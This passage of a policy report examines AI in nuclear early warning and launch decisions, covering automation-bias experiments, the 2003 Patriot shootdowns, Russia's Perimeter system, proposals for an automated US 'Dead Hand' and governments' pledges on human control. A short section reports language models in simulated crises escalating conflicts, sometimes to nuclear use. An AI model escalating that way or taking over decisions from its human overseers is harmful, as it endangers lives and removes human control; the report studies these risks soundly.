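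A faint infrared reading that is only five times as likely with a missile as without one would raise the odds by the same amount if the radar could not yet have detected anything. The two cases would look identical on a display that showed only the combined score, but they call for different actions. In the first, one of the sensors is giving misleading evidence, and the crew should find out which. In the second, the crew needs to wait for the radar.

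SIPRI adds that an unexplained recommendation from decision-support software can bias a leader towards acting. Its study concerns non-nuclear military AI, but the problem would probably be worse during a nuclear warning, because the leader would have less time to ask how the software reached its answer.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it should be followed. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden.

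Participants used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. They gave a first answer and then usually received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then change their answer.

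People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well when practising.

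These rates measure how much people relied on advice, and relying on advice is not always a bias. On average, participants identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, while guessing would have produced about 2.5. It is sensible for people who do little better than guessing to listen to an adviser with extensive training.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. These rates include all trials in those rounds, and the advice was correct in about half of them. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched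 to it 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still being tested, and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. The younger public sample barely responded to the information about testing. Military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the study can't prove it, because the cadets were better at the task from the start (77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 per cent for the public sample) and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar.

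Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that aversion was the more common error. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals of 1,592 and 516 trials are almost exactly what they would have got by counting every easier round with AI advice. Many of the supposed rejections may therefore come from people whose first answer already matched the correct advice, so they had no reason to change it.

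These results are hard to apply to a warning centre. The participants gave their own answer before receiving advice, which probably made them more independent, but a warning crew normally starts with a track that software has already selected. The experiments also tested only whether people followed a wrong recommendation, not whether they would notice something the machine had failed to report. For a filter that hides tracks, failing to notice an omission matters more than following a wrong recommendation, because it could lead to a missed launch.

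Better software can also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a classifier mislabels one track in 100 and the crew corrects 80 per cent of its errors, leaving one track in 500 mislabelled. If a better classifier mislabels only one in 400, but the crew has come to trust it and corrects just 20 per cent of its errors, one track in 500 is still left mislabelled.

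### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two Patriot accidents in the Iraq war show what can happen when trained crews rely on automated missile warnings. Patriot is a US air-defence system that detects, classifies and shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its automation was rule-based, so the accidents are evidence about how people respond to automated warnings in general, not about machine learning.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's descent matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria covered many missiles from around the world and were far broader than the known Iraqi threat required. The aircraft also did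 not reply to Patriot's electronic identification signal, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

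Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* says that automation and the speed of the response were probably enough on their own to cause this accident. That seems too strong, because the inquiry found that a working reply to one of the identification signals would have prevented the accident. But the inquiry supports the narrower point that the crew lost their best chance to discover the mistake because they acted quickly.

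After that accident, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. Hawley describes how this precaution failed. Electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the order would have this effect. There was no missile to intercept, but the interceptor's seeker locked on to a nearby US Navy F-18, and the pilot died.

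The automation had performed well at its main task. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the two mistaken firings amounted to only one per 20,500 sorties. But they were also two of the 11 engagements by US units. This is another base-rate effect. Nearly everything in the sky was friendly, so even a very low rate of mistaken firings per sortie made up a large share of engagements.

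Hawley learned from one of Patriot's engineers that its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for defending against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to work at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken interception would hardly matter. With Patriot, the Army used similar logic in crowded airspace without fully considering the difference. Moving interceptor software into nuclear warning would carry a similar risk.

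People can also make the situation worse by overruling a correct machine. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. More human control would not have helped, because the Navy had trained its crews to rely on their own judgement and these sailors were under extreme stress during a fight with Iranian vessels.

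*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the military develops software. In an earlier Patriot failure, the computer tracked incoming missiles less precisely after running continuously for a long time. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. Training crews to question warnings would not have fixed the fault.

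### Language models in war games

Language models can recommend a response to a warning as well as summarise it. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play countries in simulated international crises. All five escalated conflicts in some runs, occasionally as far as using nuclear weapons. In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, and at least one side used nuclear weapons in almost every game.

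These war games tested choices about escalation. The models did not have to read sensor data or work out whether a reported launch was real, so the results provide little evidence about AI that classifies tracks. The results are a reason for caution about software that ranks a President's options, although a model told to play a leader in a game may behave differently from one told to advise a real leader.

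### Training, displays and testing

Training can help, but it takes time that armed forces may not provide. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, and added incidents like the two shootdowns to their training. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer, crews still changed jobs before becoming fully proficient, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. The Army general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Nuclear warning crews at least get daily practice with real launches.

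A display can show the software's confidence level, which sensors support its conclusion and how it performed in tests. The cadets' response to information about testing suggests that trained users can use such information. But Kahn and colleagues caution that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A short list of what each sensor has detected, and what it should have detected by now, would probably be more useful in a three-minute assessment than a long explanation of how a neural network reached its score.

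Another safeguard is a separate channel that bypasses the AI, like the direct sensor data that showed NORAD's 1979 attack warning was false. The crew could also record its own judgement from the direct data before looking at the AI's score, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. This would take up some of the time the AI had saved, but it would give the President two assessments that were at least partly independent.

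The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing people and AI as a team, including when an opponent tries to deceive the software. A crew may work differently once it has an accurate assistant, so testing them separately is not enough. To be 95 per cent confident that a team misses no more than one attack in 100, evaluators would have to run about 300 simulated attacks without a miss. At one unannounced test a week, this would take nearly six years. Simulators could make testing much faster, but crews who know they are in a simulator may be more alert than usual.

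Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita suggest that organisations may also need to requalify users after an upgrade, which would be a considerable burden for a system that changes as often as FORGE.

Too many restrictions can make a defence useless. After the second Patriot accident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that procedure to work. Early warning leaves more room for checks because the crew that reports a launch does not also fire a weapon.

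### The case for delay

Some experts think that trying to save time is a mistake. At a meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists in February 2026, one panellist argued that delay in responding to a possible nuclear escalation can help calm it. Diplomacy and other human contacts are slow, which gives governments a chance to show restraint. The Federation contrasts this view with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, which treats the adoption of AI as a race.

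Past false alarms support the argument. In 1979, officers needed almost six minutes to judge conclusively that the apparent attack was false. That would meet the minute-17 deadline on a 30-minute flight but miss the minute-5 deadline on a 10-minute one. Petrov's alarm and the Norwegian rocket alarm also probably took less than ten minutes to resolve. In cases like these, more time before the deadline helps more than a faster first assessment, because people can gather evidence that did not exist at the start.

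A change of policy could give the President much more time to decide than AI can. If the President planned to wait for the first detonations instead of launching on warning, the deadline for deciding during a 30-minute missile flight would be at least ten minutes later, five times the gain from AI in the time budget. With submarines safe at sea, the decision could wait for hours or longer.

Waiting is risky because the attack might destroy the silos, damage the communications needed to send an order, or kill the President. The argument for delay is therefore weaker for a state without secure submarines, or for one whose leaders could not communicate with their forces after an attack.

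AI could make waiting easier by identifying which forces an attack threatens. If software showed at minute 8 that the predicted impact areas included the silos but not most command posts and communications sites, the President would have a good reason to let the deadline at minute 17 pass.

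## Why no state is thought to delegate the launch decision

When software shows a President which silos an attack threatens, the President still chooses the response. A state could go further and let the software order the launch. There is no public evidence that any state does this today, and most specialists expect states to continue leaving the decision to humans. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to hand over the decision, now or later. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, agree that most leaders are unlikely to hand it over, but expect some to feel tempted.

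Two former US officials hold a narrower view in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, said a person must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. Once nuclear weapons were in flight, McGuire expected AI to make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use.

The United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Outsiders cannot inspect the software to check whether states keep these commitments. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions, but a military would probably not publish a request for something so sensitive. The view that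 no state delegates the launch decision therefore rests mainly on incentives, since leaders seem to have little to gain from delegating and a great deal to lose.

### What counts as delegation

Delegation here means giving a machine the authority to order a launch without a person first seeing the evidence for the particular attack and deciding to launch. Several other arrangements look similar.

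| Arrangement | Who decides to launch | What happens if nobody acts | Delegation to a machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance authority for officers | Officers, if they lose contact with the leader | No launch | No |
| Automatic transmission | The leader, before the machine sends the order | The leader's order still goes out | No |
| Machine recommendation | The leader | No launch | Not formally |
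| Machine acts unless a person stops it | The machine | Launch | Yes |
| Machine acts alone | The machine | Launch | Yes |

US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave others advance authority to launch in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. An officer could misuse that authority, but a person still judges whether an attack is real. When launch orders are transmitted automatically, the main danger is a forged or garbled order.

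A recommendation is harder to classify. If software wrongly advises a launch, a leader who would reject nine in ten such recommendations cuts the risk of a mistaken war tenfold, while one who would reject only one in ten cuts it by a tenth, which is little better than delegation. Automation bias or biased data could push a leader towards accepting most wrong recommendations. Schwartz and Horowitz describe VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it mostly data that confirmed their fears, which contributed to a Soviet nuclear alert during a NATO exercise in 1983.

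A human-in-the-loop system launches only if a person acts, while a human-on-the-loop system launches unless a person stops it. If an attack kills that person or cuts off their communications, the on-the-loop system launches anyway, so putting a human on the loop is a form of delegation. In nuclear practice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, having a human in the loop has meant that people check the information from warning and command systems, deal with technical problems and make the launch decision.

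### The reasons against delegating, and the objections

The argument that states will keep the decision in human hands has five premises:

1. Nobody can undo a nuclear launch.
2. Warning of an attack is never certain.
3. A state whose weapons can survive an attack does not need to reply at once.
4. Leaders do not want to give up control.
5. Deterrence works without delegation.

**Launches are irreversible.** Failing to launch can be irreversible too, if the attack destroys the only weapons or people able to respond. But launching on a false alarm is usually the worse mistake, because it starts a nuclear war against an enemy whose forces are intact, while a state that waits during a real attack still has whatever survives. Waiting is the worse mistake only for a state that would be left with almost no ability to respond.

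**Warning is uncertain.** Bad data can mislead a leader as easily as a machine, so uncertainty alone is not a reason to prefer people. Designers could also make a machine wait for nuclear explosions, which are much easier to confirm than missiles in flight. However, the risk of a mistaken launch adds up for as long as an automatic system is switched on. If the chance were one in a million each day, the risk over 30 years would be about 1 per cent. Switching the system on only for a ten-day crisis would cut the risk to one in 100,000, if crisis days were no more dangerous than others.

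Giving the launch decision to a machine would probably be more dangerous than leaving it to people. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, points out that an adversary has strong reasons to feed false data to sensors before a conflict and to attack them once it begins. If data stopped arriving, a person might be able to find out whether the cause was an attack or a fault, but designers would have to decide in advance how a machine should respond. If the machine treated the loss of data as an attack, a broken cable could help start a war, and if it treated the loss as a fault, an enemy could disable it by cutting the cables.

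A state whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike can wait before deciding whether to retaliate. The most serious objection to this argument is that the strike might kill the leadership. Submarines that survive an attack cannot retaliate if nobody alive can order them to fire. Missiles from a submarine near the US coast could arrive before the President had finished deliberating on Blair's schedule. An enemy that expected to destroy the government in a first strike might therefore hope to escape retaliation.

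States can protect the authority to launch as well as the weapons. They can appoint successors, keep command posts in the air and give officers advance authority. A British prime minister writes sealed "letters of last resort", which tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. If each command post has an even chance of surviving, independent of the others, the chance that none survives is about 3 per cent with five posts and 0.1 per cent with ten. The posts' chances would not be independent in a cyberattack that disabled them all, but such an attack might well disable an automatic system too.

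A drawback of these measures is that every additional person with authority to launch might misuse it. They are also harder to carry out in a small state with few weapons, poor communications and a single leader who trusts nobody else.

**Leaders want control.** AI Frontiers argues that politicians are too confident in their own judgement to defer to a machine on the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian leaders are even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch.

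But a wish for control can also favour automation. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could run them. McGuire says Russia has its back-up system because Moscow does not trust its people to carry out a launch order. Leaders might also mind less about losing control if it would pass to a machine only after their death, but a false trigger could take it away while they were still alive.

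**Deterrence works already.** Retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack, since even a small chance of losing several cities is a strong reason not to start one. This argument is persuasive for attacks on a nuclear-armed state's own territory, but weaker when less is at stake, because an enemy may doubt that a leader would risk national destruction. Automating the launch decision could make a threat to retaliate in those cases more believable, which gives an aggressive state a motive to delegate even if it feels safe at home.

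### Russia's Perimeter system

Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", is the closest thing to delegation that a state has publicly acknowledged. The Soviet Union brought it into service in the mid-1980s. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, describes it as part of a wider approach to command, in which Soviet forces planned mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack. The usual account of how it works, partly from one of its developers, Valery Yarynich, has five steps:

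1. After a warning of attack, or in a crisis, the leadership sends a "preliminary command" that activates the system.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet or Russian territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks for a working link to the leadership. If the link works and no further sign of attack appears for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shuts down.
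4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers fire small command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

People therefore act at two steps, when leaders activate the system and when officers fire the rockets. *Strangelove redux* (2019), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, puts the number of officers at three. Early warning may prompt the first step, but a mistaken report of missiles cannot complete the sequence, because the sensors must also detect an explosion.

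Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether a fully automatic version of the system was built. In 1992 General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said that the system could launch every missile even if all the command centres were destroyed. General Andrian Danilevich said the same year that the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. A year later Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said that the military had turned down the design on Korobushin's own advice. Most later accounts describe a system that kept officers involved in the launch.

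If the officers are free to refuse, Perimeter leaves the launch decision to people who were given authority in advance, and automatically transmits their order. However, their instructions are secret. Officers in a sealed bunker, cut off from the government, would have little information beyond what the system gave them. If they were instructed to fire whenever its conditions were met, their presence would be a weak safeguard.

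Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and the leader died. This is a good argument against launch on warning, but it depends on the sensors working and the officers acting as intended after the leader has lost contact.

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (September 2026) draws on a review of millions of procurement documents to describe secret work at Perimeter's command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Podvig accepts that Russia recently completed a major upgrade there but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia never retired the system. He sees no sign that the basic principles of command have changed. Procurement records are good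 evidence of construction but provide little information about the officers' role. Neither account gives reason to think that Russia has added AI.

### North Korea's 2022 law

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law on its nuclear forces under which it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if an enemy attack endangered the command system. The same law gives Kim Jong Un sole power over the country's nuclear weapons.

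In the North Korean law, "automatically" more likely refers to standing orders for officers to fire if they lose contact with Kim than to a machine giving the order. Many of the country's missiles travel on mobile launchers, and crews have to drive them into position and raise them before firing. North Korea also has no satellites that could detect an attack and trigger an automatic launch. The law states official policy, presumably to persuade South Korea and the United States that killing Kim would not prevent retaliation, and is not evidence of an automatic launch system.

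Standing orders can be dangerous even when people carry them out. The law applies when the command system is in danger, a much looser condition than Perimeter's, which requires both a nuclear explosion and a loss of communications. A conventional strike on a command post, or even a communications failure during a crisis, might appear to meet the law's condition.

### The proposal for an American Dead Hand

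*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019) made the best-known public case for an automated US system. In it, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were shrinking the time a President would have to respond, perhaps to six minutes. They considered three other remedies: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first if intelligence indicated an imminent attack, and missiles stationed close enough to adversaries to put them under the same time pressure. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, select a response that the President had already approved and direct the forces to carry it out.

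Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) gave more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, proposing that a new President should work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the software would process warning data faster and remind the President of the response chosen for the most similar attack. In automatic mode, which the President could switch on during a crisis, it would match the detected attack to one of those considered earlier and authorise the chosen response. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each stage, and any disagreement would go to a person.

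The automatic mode would delegate the launch decision, although Lowther and McGiffin say that it avoids giving AI the authority to decide. The President would have chosen in advance how to respond to a given type of attack, but nobody would decide at the time whether that attack was happening, and past false alarms were errors about exactly that. The automatic mode could also act on missiles in flight, whereas Perimeter waits for an explosion.

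Requiring the algorithms to agree conflicts with the system's purpose. If three algorithms each recognise a real attack 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will recognise it only 86 per cent of the time. In about one real attack in seven, the decision would then go to a person, who might already be dead. Relaxing the requirement would fix this but let more false alarms through.

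O'Brien replied that the threat was not new, because submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades, and that a hypersonic glider on a long route is slower than an ordinary ICBM, which leaves more time. AI Frontiers argues instead that gliders get much closer before sensors detect them, which cuts decision time to less than ten minutes. Satellites can detect the rocket that carries a glider soon after launch, but ground radars pick up the glider late because it flies low, so a glider delays confirmation more than the first alert. Stealthy cruise missiles are a gap in warning, but an automated system cannot respond to a missile that no sensor has detected.

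O'Brien preferred cheaper ways to keep a President in command, including mobile command posts, letters of last resort for submarines and in-flight refuelling for the President's aircraft. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College also criticised the proposal harshly, partly because of the risk of an accidental launch. McGuire objects that removing the human decision adds substantial risk for very little benefit, because the United States has planned extensively for an attack on its leadership.

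The peacetime rehearsals are the strongest part of the proposal. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so they would first face the decision in a real attack. Rehearsals would give them practice beforehand and do not require an automatic mode.

### Testing automated threats on the public and on MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. They surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. They circulated the study in 2025 as *Out of the Loop* and published it in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*.

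Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had then threatened to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Members of the public read one version, and the MPs read both in random order.

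The table shows how the automated threat changed the answers.

| Measure | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12 points higher | Higher | No clear change (about 39% for both) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No clear change | 9 points higher |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | 13 points higher | Higher | No clear change |

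In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, while 11 per cent strongly opposed defying the ordinary one. The 2024 survey dropped a sentence stating that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The automated threat still seemed more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

The MPs' answers are puzzling because they were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, even though they did not think it more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify retreating from a machine. The result could also be due to chance. The nine-point difference amounts to only ten or eleven MPs, and a difference that large would appear about 2 per cent of the time if automation had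 no effect. Because the researchers tested three outcomes on the MPs, this is suggestive but not strong evidence.

The scenario also removes the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that the automatic system is switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that a real government would struggle to do this, since it would not show its code to an enemy and would have good reason to bluff. NATO aircraft fly near Estonia every day, so a system with this trigger would need to tell a patrol from an attack. The results show that an automated threat might give an aggressor a modest advantage if people believed it, but not that a leader would risk an accidental nuclear war to get that advantage.

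### When the pressure to delegate would grow

Schwartz and Horowitz expect the temptation to delegate the launch decision to be greatest for a state that fears a stronger enemy could kill its leaders, or one that is losing a conventional war. Faster conventional warfare could make states more afraid of both. A government that distrusts its own officers has another reason to automate, and its claim to have automated would be easier to believe.

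The stress of a crisis could also make leaders more willing to delegate the launch decision. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes a war game run by the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider. Players who feared a total breakdown of their command system wanted to fully automate nuclear launch surprisingly often. The game was short, and the players rarely explained how they would do it. A real state could hardly build such a system in the middle of a crisis, but it could build one beforehand and leave it switched off, as Russia reportedly does with Perimeter.

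Better tracking of submarines would weaken the strongest argument for waiting. In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire said the United States could not count on hiding vessels that large even over the next five to ten years. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the White House, did not think detection was close, but said even a 10 per cent rise in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces. If a state lost confidence in its submarines, it would probably turn first to launch on warning, more mobile missiles or wider advance authority to launch, all of which leave the decision to a person. Delegating the decision to a machine would become more attractive if the state also expected its leaders to die before they could give an order.

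Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces, a binding ban on automated launch and a public threat of sanctions against states that build such systems. Outsiders could hardly verify a ban. Stronger second-strike forces need no verification, but they help only if the command system also survives. A state that improved its submarines but left all launch authority with one person in the capital would still have a reason to build a Dead Hand.

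## What governments have promised about human control

A government that has no wish to let a machine order a nuclear launch gives up little by promising never to do so. It would give up more by promising to keep people in control of early warning, because software already discards much of what the sensors detect before anyone sees it. Official commitments differ on whether human control extends to early warning, often by only a few words.

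### The 2022 promises

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep people in the loop for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Informing that decision includes early warning and attack assessment, since that is how a President would learn of an attack.

It is unclear how early in the warning process the US commitment applies. On a strict reading, a person would have to approve every step that affects what the President hears, including a filter's decision to hide a track. The US can hardly have meant this, because warning satellites were already using onboard processing to pick out likely events in 2022, and nobody could review each one. A more workable reading would require a person to check any report of an attack before it goes to the President. That would help prevent false alarms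 but not missed launches, because if software discards a real missile's track, there is no report to check. The false-track filter would satisfy even the strict reading if it labelled doubtful tracks and left them on the screen.

Saalman noted in February 2026 that the Trump administration had not published its own posture review, which made it harder to tell whether US policy was changing. A new administration can replace a posture review without asking Congress because it is not a law. General Cotton's promise in March 2025 to keep a human in the loop suggests that the general policy survived the change of president, but it is weaker evidence that the wording about informing decisions also survived.

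Britain and France made almost the same promise. In a joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in July 2022, they and the United States promised to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Because it covers informing decisions, the promise also applies to early warning. But "involvement" is looser than "in the loop", since it could describe someone who can only stop a machine. Britain cannot fully keep this promise alone because it relies on American satellite warning.

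Britain's defence AI strategy, published a month earlier, was narrower. It promised "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI the strategic systems might use. A prime minister could act on a fully automated attack assessment without breaking that promise.

The US government tried to get other countries to adopt the broader wording. It put the phrase into a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023, but the final version that November left it out. The phrase reappeared in the Blueprint for Action from a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. Saalman counts 63 countries that endorsed the Blueprint, which is not legally binding. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it, while China and India did not.

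### US law and China's two formulas

In December 2024, Congress put a narrower promise into law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions. This policy covers carrying out a decision but not informing one. A 2023 bill would have gone further by banning federal money for an autonomous nuclear launch, but it expired with that Congress in January 2025. Only Congress can repeal the narrow promise, so it has a firmer legal basis than the broad one.

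In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the agreement, so neither could easily deny it later. The agreement does not mention early-warning systems.

A year later, according to Saalman, China's white paper on arms control called for human control over "relevant weapon systems" without singling out nuclear ones. China had used the same phrase at the United Nations in 2021. The phrase could also include armed drones, but it may leave out early warning, since an infrared satellite is not a weapon. Saalman takes the change as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could shift again. A less worrying explanation is that the white paper used general language because it covered every kind of arms control. Nothing in the wording withdraws the 2024 agreement.

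### The vote at the United Nations

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by Mexico, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 100 states voted for it. Of the five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, and China abstained.

The resolution called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole, which in American usage include the warning sensors. Su and colleagues point out that countries define NC3 differently. The US definition includes awareness of the military situation, while in China the term refers mainly to command and control software. A rule about "NC3" could therefore cover American warning satellites but not Chinese ones.

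Three of the four states that voted against had already promised human control, so the votes are weak evidence of what governments think of it. Those three may have objected to other parts of the text, or to the General Assembly setting any rules for their nuclear forces. The fourth, Russia, had made no such promise, so its vote is more worrying.

### The US–China channel for AI incidents

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced two agreements on AI, one for a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and one for a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two countries' official texts side by side. They match closely, but the American text uses President Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term.

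The US and China have not publicly defined "incident" or the duty to report one. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet does not specify what would count. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. Suppose Chinese warning software reported ten American missiles that did not exist. A call to Washington might settle the matter in minutes, but China would have to admit that it doubted its own warning system to a country that might be attacking it. Agreeing beforehand that a suspected false warning counts as an incident would make that call easier.

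During the same visit, the two armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). This agreement may matter more for early warning, because officers who run warning centres are better placed to answer a question about a missile track than officials who deal with AI companies. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) described the Chinese statement as light on details.

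In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China had launched their AI dialogue, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The dialogue may not go far. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Agreed rules for warning software could easily draw that objection.

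### Shenzhen: two accounts of one meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should be launched without a human involved. His remarks appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

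A nuclear strike is a major military action. Whether the understanding also covers early warning depends on which of Bessent's sentences one relies on. Judging that a group of missiles is an attack could count as a military decision, but it does not launch an operation.

The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. His proposal concerns AI in general. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on "super intelligence", but neither report mentions military decisions.

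China has not contradicted Bessent, and summit accounts often leave things out. But only one side has described the understanding, through its finance minister on television, which makes it weaker than the 2024 agreement that both governments put in writing. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work.

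### The three-way declaration

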